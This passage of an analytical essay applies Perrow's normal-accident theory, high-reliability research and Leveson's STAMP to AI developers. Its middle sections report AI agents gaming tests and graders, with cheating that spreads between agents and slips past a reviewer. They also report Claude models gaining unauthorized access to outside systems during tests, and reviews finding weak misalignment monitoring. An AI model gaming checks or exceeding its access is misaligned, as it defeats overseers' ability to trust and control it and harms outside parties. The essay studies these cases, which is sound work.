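Perrow's doubts about safeguards apply above all to redundancy, the use of backups in case a part fails. The space shuttle Challenger had a second rubber seal, or O-ring, as a backup. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) says that the failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second. Confidence in the backup also helped persuade managers that the shuttle would survive a launch in cold weather. At Chernobyl, the operators were testing a new safety system when they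 lost control of the reactor.

Some simple arithmetic shows how an extra safeguard can do harm. Suppose that each of *n* independent safeguards misses 10 per cent of hazards. Suppose also that, for each hazard, every pair of safeguards has a 0.2 per cent chance of interacting in a way that causes an accident. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance of an accident is roughly

0.1ⁿ + 0.002 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

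This comes to 10 per cent with one safeguard, 1.2 per cent with two and 0.7 per cent with three. With four it rises to 1.21 per cent, slightly worse than with two. The fourth safeguard therefore makes the system less safe, whereas in the case of common-cause failure it only added almost no protection. The numbers are invented, and in a real system the chance of a harmful interaction would be very hard to estimate, because nobody foresees these events.

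Leveson and colleagues find Perrow's case against redundancy compelling but reject his conclusion. Backups are among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Engineers do better to remove a hazard or make it much less likely by other means, which often adds no complexity.

### The advice without the politics

The main lesson Hendrycks and colleagues take from Perrow is that organizations cannot prevent every accident in a complex system, so they should concentrate on keeping accidents from growing into catastrophes. They think this applies especially to deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, because its systems are less reliable than the parts of a chemical plant and even their makers do not fully understand them. But the Overview's paragraph on Perrow describes complexity without mentioning coupling. Without coupling, the theory would wrongly predict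 system accidents at universities, which are complex but loosely coupled. The omission is odd because coupling allows a small accident to spread, and loosening it is the obvious way to follow the Overview's own advice. A page later, the Overview recommends releasing new systems slowly, which loosens coupling by giving people time to notice a flaw before it affects everyone.

In the textbook, Hendrycks gives both conditions and recommends reducing one or both where possible. He also warns that backups add complexity. For instance, several monitoring systems might give staff contradictory instructions and leave them unsure which to believe. His example of reducing complexity, colour-coded wires and plugs that fit only one socket, is less apt. These measures prevent wiring errors, which are component failures in Perrow's terms, but do little about failures that interact.

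CAIS also leaves out the political half of the theory. Perrow thought elites were having more and more risky systems built while other people bore much of the danger. One large reinsurance company found that it made more money by trading the currencies in which it collected premiums than by insuring property carefully, so it cut back on inspectors and took on riskier buildings. The public suffered the extra fires and explosions. Accident investigations tend to protect the same interests. If investigators blame the operators, the company only has to train or replace them, not redesign the plant.

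Perrow concluded that some systems could do so much harm that society should abandon them, scale them back sharply, or redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled. Neither CAIS text includes this conclusion in its discussion of his theory. The Overview calls for legal liability for AI developers and says public control of general-purpose AI may eventually be necessary, because private companies may never take full account of the risks. But it makes these proposals in its sections on malicious use and the AI race. Its section on organizational risks mainly recommends that AI companies become better organizations.

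CAIS's premises seem to support Perrow's conclusion. If accidents with advanced AI are inevitable and some could end in extinction, then better management is a weak response and there is a strong case for not building such systems, at least until their designs are very different. CAIS could reply that one company or country cannot abandon AI on everyone's behalf. That may be true, but competition does not make the accidents any less likely.

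### Disasters that Perrow thought avoidable

The Overview supports its claim that accidents are inevitable with Challenger, Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. But Perrow wrote that Challenger and Chernobyl were not truly system accidents, and neither were the chemical leak at Bhopal and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. He held that designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes in each case, and that the accident was "clearly avoidable". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) likewise reports that Perrow, in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, contrasted Bhopal, Challenger and Chernobyl with normal accidents and attributed them to serious failures of management. Sverdlovsk does not fit the theory either, since Hendrycks and colleagues trace the leak to a procedural failure and poor maintenance.

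Perrow's theory therefore explains only one of the four disasters, Three Mile Island. The other three show that organizations often fail to prevent avoidable accidents, which is a different claim. Hendrycks and colleagues do not distinguish between the two claims. They call accidents inevitable and, in the next paragraph, blame Challenger on "organizational negligence". Both statements could be true if, among many organizations, some are bound to be negligent. That is plausible, but it implies that better management would help, whereas Perrow thought normal accidents would happen even under good management. The Overview's disasters support its practical advice better than its theory.

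Bhopal also led Perrow to think about why catastrophes are so rare. For decades, hundreds of chemical plants had been capable of a similar disaster, but only one had suffered it. The US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as bad, but other conditions were missing, such as a crowded neighbourhood with no warning or a wind blowing towards people. Even where accidents are normal, explaining why they happen does not show that one of them will become a catastrophe.

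### Whether AI systems meet the two conditions

Where an AI system belongs on Perrow's chart depends on how people use it. A chatbot's internal workings may be impossible to understand, but when it drafts a letter, the coupling is loose because the person who asked for the letter can read it and throw it away. The same model can be part of a tightly coupled system if it runs software by itself and other programs immediately act on what it does.

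Maas, in a 2018 paper that *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* summarizes, argued that even narrow AI systems are prone to normal accidents, for four reasons:

- they are complex and opaque
- they interact at high speed
- their designers have other objectives besides safety
- developers are racing one another

The same book refers readers to a 2023 paper by Bianchi and colleagues. Opacity corresponds fairly well to complexity, and speed to coupling. Competing objectives and races are pressures on the people who build the systems. In Perrow's account, such pressures make small failures more common and so give them more chances to interact, but the typical system accident happens without these pressures.

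*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) points out that automation can tighten the links between the parts of a system and speed events up until people have no time to step in. The evidence on this kind of coupling predates modern AI. In 2007, a group of eight F-22 fighter jets flew across the international date line, and a software fault knocked out their navigation, their fuel subsystems and part of their communications. AI can also make systems more complex. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that giving AI components a broader role in a system makes the system harder for its operators to understand, and so makes normal accidents more common.

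Not all errors that spread are system accidents, though. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little human direction, can pass a mistake to another that accepts it as correct. Barrak studied a system in which a planner, an executor and a critic worked in sequence. A flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected few of the earlier errors. The agents were tightly coupled, but their interactions were simple, and a more reliable planner would have solved much of the problem.

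Perrow came to think that the theory suits single systems, such as a plant or an aircraft, better than the world as a whole. Many computers failed when their clocks reached the year 2000, but he was reassured that the failures stayed separate. Widely used AI models may be less reassuring, because thousands of copies can share a flaw and fail together without any connection between them. But that would be a common-cause failure, which can be explained without Perrow's theory. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly points out that anyone who applies the theory to a particular use of AI needs to say which interactions are dangerous.

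### How cheating spreads among AI agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) examines one such interaction in 17 preregistered experiments with a total of 20,111 AI agents. About four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid gave the agents programming problems that they could not solve honestly, because one of the tests expected a wrong answer and every correct program failed it. The agents had instructions not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

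Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Agents in teams could open a shared file that showed their teammates' code from the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer checked the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. However, the rejected code stayed in a shared file meant to help the agents work together, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat there copied the behaviour. In terms of the Swiss cheese model, the reviewer was a slice with almost no holes, but the cheating bypassed it through the shared file. This is close to what Perrow meant by an unexpected interaction, and testing the reviewer alone would not have revealed it.

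Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no label showing whether the check had accepted it. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12 per cent were cheating after three rounds.

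Some of the results fit Perrow less well. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat. In one experiment, cheating began without a planted example, and 33 per cent of team members cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents cheated even when they worked alone. That looks like an ordinary design error that could be fixed by deleting a line. The cheating in the networks also did not last, as none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

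The choice of model also made a large difference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Changing the model was enough to prevent the failure here, although Perrow expected better parts to be of limited help in a badly structured system. Vaid warns that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one.

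Cheating can also spread quickly when nobody has planted it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes a report by Google DeepMind on 100 agents working together on 71 open problems. The agents solved 37 of them in 57 minutes. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and the group "solved" the other 34 in the next 27 minutes, less than a quarter of the time the operators at Three Mile Island had to close one valve.

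Agents in ordinary use may not be as easily led. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says it is not yet clear how strong such influence is in real incidents. In one case, agents found a message board where others were sharing exploits, but they probably found it only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### Can anything refute the theory?

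If a complex and tightly coupled system has an accident, the theory seems right, and if it has none, a defender can say that the accident is still to come. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* makes this point about past records, which can never exclude a future normal accident. The word "inevitable" adds to the difficulty. If a system has a probability *p* of an accident each year, the chance of at least one accident in *n* years is

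1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

and this approaches certainty for any *p* above zero. A reactor design with a one in 400 chance per year has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one accident in 400 years of operation. With a one in 10,000 chance, the figure is about 4 per cent. In the long run an accident is inevitable with either design, but no sensible regulator would treat them alike, and Perrow's theory does not say which figure applies. The same is true of the Overview's claim that AI accidents are inevitable.

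In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins objects that Perrow's theory covers very few accidents, that its concepts are ill-defined, and that some important parts of it appear to be wrong. Leveson and colleagues point out that Perrow places whole industries on his chart, although designs vary within each industry and engineers can change them. Air traffic control, for example, is safe largely because engineers have made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and plenty of space between aircraft. The chart also does not match the accident record. Nuclear weapons and aircraft are in the most dangerous quarter, yet no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident and commercial flying was remarkably safe. Oil refineries, which Leveson and colleagues count as manufacturing, had high accident rates.

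Perrow acknowledged part of the problem in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote. He said he might have inferred how complex and coupled an industry was from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. In that case, the chart would restate the record it was supposed to explain. The vagueness also appears in AI research. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses "strong coupling" for agents that are too close and too similar, which is nearer to a shared weakness than to Perrow's lack of slack.

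Perrow's chart is about system accidents, which he thought were rare everywhere. He expected linear industries such as mining to have many accidents caused by component failures. A high accident total in mining or a low one in aviation is therefore consistent with his theory. High-reliability researchers argue that some groups avoid serious accidents even with very hazardous technology. But a few good safety records are weak evidence about rare events, and some of those groups run loosely coupled systems.

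To test the theory properly, researchers have to measure complexity and coupling before they count accidents. Perrow cites a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker that did roughly this for the petroleum industry, and says that it supports and even extends his theory. Such a test answers the charge that no evidence could count against him, at least for plants whose structure researchers can measure. Leveson and colleagues also accept that complexity and coupling are sources of risk, and call Perrow's identification of them a substantial contribution. But they deny that this makes accidents in a given industry inevitable, since engineers can choose simpler designs with more slack. Vaid's experiments suggest that, for AI agents, such choices might include accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests and making sure that warnings reach the other agents before a cheat is accepted.

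## High-reliability organizations: how some groups avoid disaster

Perrow thought that complex, tightly coupled systems needed both strict central control and freedom for their operators, and that no organization could easily provide both. In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that seemed to provide both. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that she started the work with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, and that Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. They used the term high-reliability organizations (HROs) for organizations that had had many chances to fail catastrophically but had not done so.

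### On the deck of an aircraft carrier

The group studied nuclear power plants, electricity grids and air traffic control, but its most surprising case was the aircraft carrier. Grid operators and air traffic controllers rely on long training and stable teams. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts found that the US Navy ran carriers very well without either. Crews were young and mostly inexperienced, half of a carrier's officers left each year, and the crew had to rebuild its working routines about every eighteen months.

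Aircraft carriers avoided disaster partly because of who could make decisions. La Porte and Consolini reported in 1991 that even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing, despite the Navy's chain of command. Carriers had backups for people as well as equipment. At least three people controlled the setting of the arresting gear, which stops a plane as it lands, and a senior officer oversaw them. Staff knew almost everything technical about their work but still worried that they had missed something.

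These habits suggest an answer to Perrow's dilemma. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, high-reliability organizations centralize their goals and culture but decentralize their decisions. A sailor who shares the captain's priorities can act in seconds without waiting for orders. The Berkeley researchers concluded that good organization could prevent serious accidents even in the systems that worried Perrow.

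### Five habits and their equivalents in an AI company

Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, later explained what people in these organizations do from day to day. They described reliability as something staff must keep achieving through shared alertness, which they called collective mindfulness, and identified five habits behind it. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, applied these habits to AI, and Hendrycks follows him in the textbook. Both mainly discuss how AI systems could help a careful organization. They say less about how a company that builds AI should run itself, but most of the habits are easy to apply there.

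The first is preoccupation with failure. HROs study near misses as well as accidents, and take a quiet period as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. An AI developer with this habit would investigate every time a model got around a restriction, even if no harm followed. Hendrycks thinks AI systems are good at detecting anomalies but not near misses, so people would still have to judge which harmless events had nearly caused harm.

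HROs are also reluctant to simplify. They hire people with varied backgrounds and have them challenge one another's explanations. If a model cheated on a test, an AI developer following this practice would fix the test and also ask the people who trained the model, and others with no stake in the answer, why it had cheated. Hendrycks suggests that AI systems could carry out some of these adversarial reviews, although a reviewer built the same way as the model it reviews might share its blind spots.

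Sensitivity to operations means a few people always have a detailed picture of what the system is doing and check whether its known inputs explain its behaviour. In an AI company, they would watch training runs and the AI agents working on the company's own computers. Commitment to resilience means practising for surprises. A developer might rehearse its response to the theft of a model, or to an agent that had started copying itself elsewhere. It could also ask an AI system to invent scenarios the staff had not thought of.

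The last habit is called "under-specification of structures". Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and news of a problem spreads through the whole organization instead of following a fixed reporting line. For example, a junior engineer who saw something strange could pause a training run and explain later.

Dietterich also thinks AI should not be used in some settings, such as for face recognition in police body cameras. At 15 public events, face recognition helped the South Wales police catch 234 people with outstanding warrants, but it also raised 2,451 false alarms, more than ten for every correct one. He thinks a police force could cope with this if officers carefully checked each alarm, but an officer facing a person who may be armed has no time to check.

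His final suggestion is less convincing. He wants AI systems to watch their human colleagues for complacency, hubris and similar faults, and to have the power to halt operations when they find any. This might suit a power plant, but in an AI company, where the hazard is the AI, it would give the system authority over the people who are supposed to monitor it.

### What Hendrycks and colleagues advise

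In the Overview, Hendrycks and colleagues use these organizations as evidence that a strong safety culture can prevent catastrophe. By safety culture they mean attitudes as well as rules: leaders are committed to safety, all staff take personal responsibility for it, and anyone can raise a problem without fear of punishment. As an example of a weak safety culture, the Overview repeats a former launch officer's account that, before 1977, the US Air Force set the codes for unlocking its intercontinental missiles to eight zeros.

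They also recommend a questioning attitude and a security mindset. Someone with a questioning attitude keeps checking whether current conditions are as safe as everyone assumes. A security mindset, which they take from computer security, goes further and looks for ways an attacker could make the system fail. For example, an engineer with a questioning attitude might ask whether a filter for harmful requests still works, while one with a security mindset would try to get a harmful request past it. Aircraft carriers and power plants have less need of a security mindset, because most of their hazards don't come from attackers.

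The rest of the advice concerns the company's structure and procedures:

- a chief risk officer, who reviews decisions to train or release models so that they do not depend on the chief executive's whims
- an internal audit team that reports directly to the board
- plans that assign responsibilities in advance for security breaches and for destructive behaviour by an AI system
- positive evidence that a model will be safe, which the company must provide before training starts
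- at least 30 per cent of research scientists working on safety

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that 30 per cent of a company's scientists work on safety, but they do not derive the figure. They compare it with the research literature, which they say has fifty papers on general AI capabilities for every paper on safety. A company that divided its scientists in that ratio would have about 2 per cent of them working on safety, so reaching the target would mean a fifteenfold increase.

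Most of these measures would also make sense in a bank, and the role of chief risk officer comes partly from finance. The Overview's story of a careless AI company shows how little such roles may achieve. The company hires a chief risk officer only to satisfy a regulator. When the officer resigns over ignored warnings, a non-disparagement agreement keeps the reason secret, and the replacement quickly approves the next model.

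Building a safety culture is harder than creating a new position. Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, wrote that a safety culture forms slowly and is shaped by an organization's history, leadership, morale and surroundings. An AI company can appoint an auditor in a month, but it has no quick way to gain long experience with its technology.

### Safety relative to capabilities

Part of the Overview's advice has no equivalent on an aircraft carrier, because research that makes an AI system safer in one respect can also make it more capable. Better arresting gear does not usually make the planes more dangerous. For example, companies train models to give answers that users prefer, which reduces offensive language, a common measure of safety. But users also prefer clever assistants, so the same training makes models better at planning and writing code, which could make them more dangerous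 if misused.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that safety must improve relative to general capabilities, and that companies should measure both. Suppose that, in earlier models, each extra point on a capability test came with half a point on a safety test. A new model then gains 20 points in capability and 12 in safety. The relative improvement is

12 − 0.5 × 20 = 2

because ten of the 12 points are what the trend would predict anyway. If the model had gained only eight points in safety, it would have fallen behind the trend even though its safety score had risen. A company that advertised those eight points as a safety achievement would be guilty of what Hendrycks and colleagues call safetywashing.

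CAIS researchers tested the idea in a 2024 paper, *Safetywashing*, by comparing dozens of models' scores on safety tests with their scores on tests of general capability. On many of the safety tests, scores rose closely with capability. A developer could therefore report steady progress on them without doing any safety research.

This is a good rule for choosing research projects, since there is little point in paying for progress that would happen anyway, but it is a weaker measure of risk. The Overview treats relative improvement as necessary for reducing overall risk, but it may be neither necessary nor sufficient. If more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes, their users are safer, even if the improvement was on trend. And in the example above, two extra points of safety may not make up for the danger of 20 extra points of capability.

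### Safe or lucky?

The Berkeley researchers chose organizations with good safety records. Leveson and colleagues object that studying only these organizations cannot show that their habits caused the records. If 100 plants each have a 2 per cent chance of disaster every year, about 55 will have had no disaster after 30 years, through luck alone. Researchers who visited only those 55 might find admirable habits in many of them, but they would also have to visit the other 45 to learn whether the habits had made any difference.

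In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used formerly classified archives to reveal a history of close calls with nuclear weapons. None had ever detonated by accident, and that record had seemed to support the optimists. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a military site in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off sabotage alarms across the region. At an airfield in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots prepared to take off in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. Someone stopped them by driving towards the runway and flashing a car's headlights.

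Perrow's supporters can point out that a bear and a faulty alarm nearly sent up planes carrying nuclear weapons at an especially dangerous time. Their opponents can reply that no plane took off because somebody noticed the mistake and improvised, as people in an HRO are supposed to. Leveson and colleagues think Sagan's whole collection can be read both ways, and Hendrycks leaves the question open in the textbook.

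Counting near misses does not settle it either. Suppose an organization has had 30 near misses and no disasters. If each had had a 50 per cent chance of becoming a disaster, this record would be almost impossible. But if the chance was 5 per cent, the probability of such a record is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

or about one in five. The same organization should expect one or two disasters in its next 30 near misses. A clean record therefore rules out a very unreliable organization but not a dangerous one. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, gives a similar warning about nuclear deterrence: the absence of detonations in populated areas since 1945 does not show that one is unlikely in future.

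The way each near miss ended is more informative. If a planned safeguard stopped it and several others were still in reserve, the organization was probably robust. If only the last safeguard held, or the wind blew the right way, it was probably lucky. Even this test can be hard to apply, since the driver in Wisconsin could be evidence of either luck or a resilient workforce.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* describes how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories by applying them to different periods in an organization's life. High-reliability theory applies while good habits last. Once daily practice has drifted from the written procedures, an emergency can cause the kind of accident Perrow expected. This is plausible, but it lets defenders of high-reliability theory explain away any accident by saying that the organization had already stopped being highly reliable.

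### Conditions that AI companies lack

In the textbook, Hendrycks reports four reasons to doubt that other organizations can copy the HROs, and all four matter for AI. Leveson and colleagues explain them in more detail.

The successful organizations understood their technology almost completely, and it changed slowly. Air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years, and carrier aviation had seen only a few major changes in nearly 75 years, such as jet aircraft and the angled flight deck. The Navy's young crews suggest that a stable workforce is unnecessary, but the technology they worked with changed little. An AI company changes its technology with each new model, and Hendrycks and colleagues stress that nobody fully understands how deep learning systems work. Hendrycks writes in the textbook that these conditions cannot be reproduced in all systems, "especially not in those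 operating new technologies". This fits awkwardly with the previous page, where he recommends the same organizations as a guide to developing AI.

Safety was also part of the carriers' mission. The Berkeley researchers observed them in peacetime, when the Navy could cancel flights in bad weather without losing much. Most companies exist to do something else, and safety limits how they may do it. Before the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a deadline for completing the International Space Station. The countdown showed staff that the deadline was urgent, whatever managers said about safety. The Overview recommends that AI companies treat safety as a key objective rather than a constraint. Leveson and colleagues would probably find this unrealistic for a company that must compete to sell its models. They think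 such organizations need better ways of deciding how much risk to accept.

Several of the HROs were also loosely coupled, so they are poor evidence against Perrow. Aircraft carriers and air traffic controllers, for example, can delay or divert planes. Hendrycks and colleagues include loose coupling in their list of design principles for AI companies. But if loose coupling explains the HROs' good safety records, engineers deserve much of the credit that HRO theorists give to culture.

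Finally, local decisions are not always safe. Sailors on a carrier can abort a landing but cannot order one, and the sky around the ship is usually almost empty. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly into the path of a plane taking off from a crossing runway, and Leveson and colleagues report recent near misses of this kind. AI companies could let any engineer pause a training run, because pausing is almost always safe. Switching off a model that hospitals rely on is more like abandoning a landing at a busy airport, and would need a plan made in advance by someone with a view of the whole system.

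These criticisms weaken the optimism about high-reliability organizations more than the advice drawn from them. A company that does not understand its technology has more to learn from near misses than one that does, so it should study them more carefully. But it cannot cite aircraft carriers as proof that good management would make advanced AI safe.

### What outside reviewers found

AI companies have begun to adopt some of these habits, especially adversarial review. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a trial assessment of the danger that its own models might act against its wishes. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that such actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one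 by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) then assessed the risks from AI agents working inside four developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists ways its assessment might be wrong. For example, models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, or might realize more often that they are being tested. METR reviewed the part on misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training.

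The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

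METR had much more access for the work it published in November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, though METR could still publish its main conclusions. People in an HRO pass along news of a problem until it reaches someone who understands it, but here commercial secrecy keeps much of that news inside the company.

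Anthropic's handling of its own incidents is also mixed. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed some. Staff discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident from January. They then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

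A search on that scale looks like preoccupation with failure. But the fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, which suggests nobody had the detailed view of operations that HROs try to maintain. Preparing for the outside review exposed the gap, so the review was useful even before METR had read anything.

The August report also discloses mistakes in training and security. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses several of them, including one in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. An HRO would disclose such mistakes, but it would also have tried harder to prevent them.

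In 2025 California passed SB 53, which forbids developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, and requires the largest developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally. The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, whereas any sailor on an aircraft carrier can stop a landing.

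None of these companies has caused a catastrophe so far, but that does not yet make them high-reliability organizations. The Berkeley researchers used that label for organizations that could have failed catastrophically many times and did not. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right that the risk was low mainly because capabilities were limited, then Anthropic's record up to July 2026 is little evidence of how well it would manage a model capable of catastrophe.

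## Systems-theoretic safety: accidents as failures of control

The engineer Nancy Leveson thinks the high-reliability researchers confused reliability with safety, since an organization can be very reliable and still be unsafe. In the early 2000s she proposed the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which explains accidents as failures to enforce the limits that keep a system safe. Unlike Perrow's theory, STAMP comes with a detailed method that engineers can use to find weaknesses in companies as well as machines before an accident happens.

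### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson treats safety as an emergent property, meaning it belongs to a whole system rather than to any one part. Whether a valve is safe, for example, depends on what flows through it and what happens when it closes.

*Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson's 2012 book, illustrates this with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. The port's ramp could not reach the upper car deck at high tide, so the crew filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. The crewman who should have closed the bow doors was asleep in his cabin. The officer who should have checked them had already gone back to the wheelhouse to keep to the timetable. The captain could not see the doors and had no indicator light, so he assumed they were shut. Water flooded the open car deck and ran to one side when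 the ship turned. Leveson argues that the people who planned the ship, the harbour and the timetable each decided sensibly on the information they had, but did not know how their decisions would combine.

STAMP describes such a system as a hierarchy of control. Governments set limits for companies, companies for managers, managers for operators, and operators for equipment. Leveson calls these limits safety constraints. One constraint on the ferry would be that it must not sail with its bow doors open. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies Leveson's work to AI and explains that control in this sense includes physical design, regulation and workplace culture as well as direct commands. He lists four things that any controller needs, whether it is a person or a machine:

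- a goal, including the constraints to enforce
- a way to act on the process
- feedback about the state of the process
- a model of the process, meaning a picture of its present state and how it behaves

The captain of the *Herald* had a goal and a way to act, since he could have stayed at the dock. But he had no feedback about the doors, so his model of the ship was wrong. Leveson thinks accidents often happen when a controller's model does not match the process being controlled.

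Investigators who look for failures of control reach different conclusions from those who look for a root cause. In June 1972, a cargo door on a DC-10 airliner opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged the control cables, but the pilot had taught himself to steer with the engines and landed safely. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and looked only for a way to stop handlers from forcing it. Less than two years later, another DC-10 lost its cargo door and crashed near Paris, killing 346 people. US regulators then ordered changes to the aircraft, and in 1975 they required all wide-bodied jets to withstand a hole of twenty square feet. That rule is a constraint in Leveson's sense because it keeps the aircraft under control regardless of what caused the hole.

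### How working parts lost a spacecraft

The standard example of an accident without a broken part is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in December 1999. The lander was supposed to slow its descent with engines and switch them off on touchdown. Thomas (2024), an introduction to Leveson's methods, presents such a loss as a failure in a control loop. The legs shook as they unfolded, and the computer received a signal that meant touchdown. Its model of the process was now wrong, so it shut off the engines, which would have been correct on the ground. According to slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, the lander was 40 metres above the surface when its engines stopped. The craft sent no data during its descent, so nobody observed these events, but investigators considered this the most probable explanation.

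On this account, the legs unfolded, the sensors reacted to the movement, and the software registered a landing and shut down the engines. The design did not effectively constrain the software to ignore signals sent before the lander could have touched down. The *STPA Primer* calls this a component-interaction accident, as opposed to one in which a component fails.

Software that mistakes a shaking leg for a landing could itself be considered a faulty part, depending on what its specification required, so the line between the two kinds of accident is less sharp than the example suggests. But testing the software against an incomplete specification would not have found the problem. Dobbe quotes Leveson's judgement that nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements, not coding errors.

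Some invented numbers show why better parts would not have helped much. Suppose that the legs, sensors and software each work as specified in 99.9 per cent of landings, and that the shaking produces a fatal signal in half of all landings. If any failed part also causes a crash, the chance of a crash is

1 − 0.999³ × 0.5 ≈ 50.15 per cent

Making every part ten times more reliable lowers this only to about 50.02 per cent, whereas adding one software rule would lower it to about 0.3 per cent.

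An unreliable system can also be safe. The best protections against detonating a nuclear bomb by accident also make it less likely to explode when someone wants it to. A chatbot that fails to answer half the time is unreliable, but it is dangerous only if somebody depends on the answer. Leveson concludes in *Engineering a Safer World* that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

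### What CAIS took from Leveson

In the Overview, Hendrycks and colleagues adapt Leveson's hierarchy for one diagram. In the caption, they write that reducing risk means "addressing the broader sociotechnical system, including corporations". The surrounding paragraphs discuss measuring safety relative to capabilities and do not explain constraints, feedback or process models. The diagram shows that many institutions affect the safety of AI, but not how to tell whether those institutions are in control of it.

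In the textbook, Hendrycks goes much further, presenting safety as something that each level of an organization enforces on the level below. He describes four aspects of a system that a STAMP analysis should cover. The first is the safety structure, meaning the people and safeguards that prevent each unsafe condition. The second is how this structure can weaken over time, for instance when competition leads staff to skip checks. The third is what operators need to know about the system, including the conditions its designers assumed. The fourth is the political and cultural setting, such as a government that wants quick results.

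Hendrycks adds a table of old assumptions about accidents and the new ones that replace them. The table leaves out part of Leveson's argument that appears in the seven lessons Dobbe takes from her book.

| Old assumption | Leveson's replacement | In the textbook's table? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable parts make a system safe | High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient | Partly: "not sufficient" only |
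| Accidents are chains of events | Accidents are complex processes involving the whole sociotechnical system | Yes, as two entries |
| Probabilities are the best way to assess risk | Other ways of understanding risk may be better | No |
| Most accidents are the operator's fault | Operators' errors are products of their environment | Yes |
| Reliable software is safe | Making software more reliable does little for safety | No |
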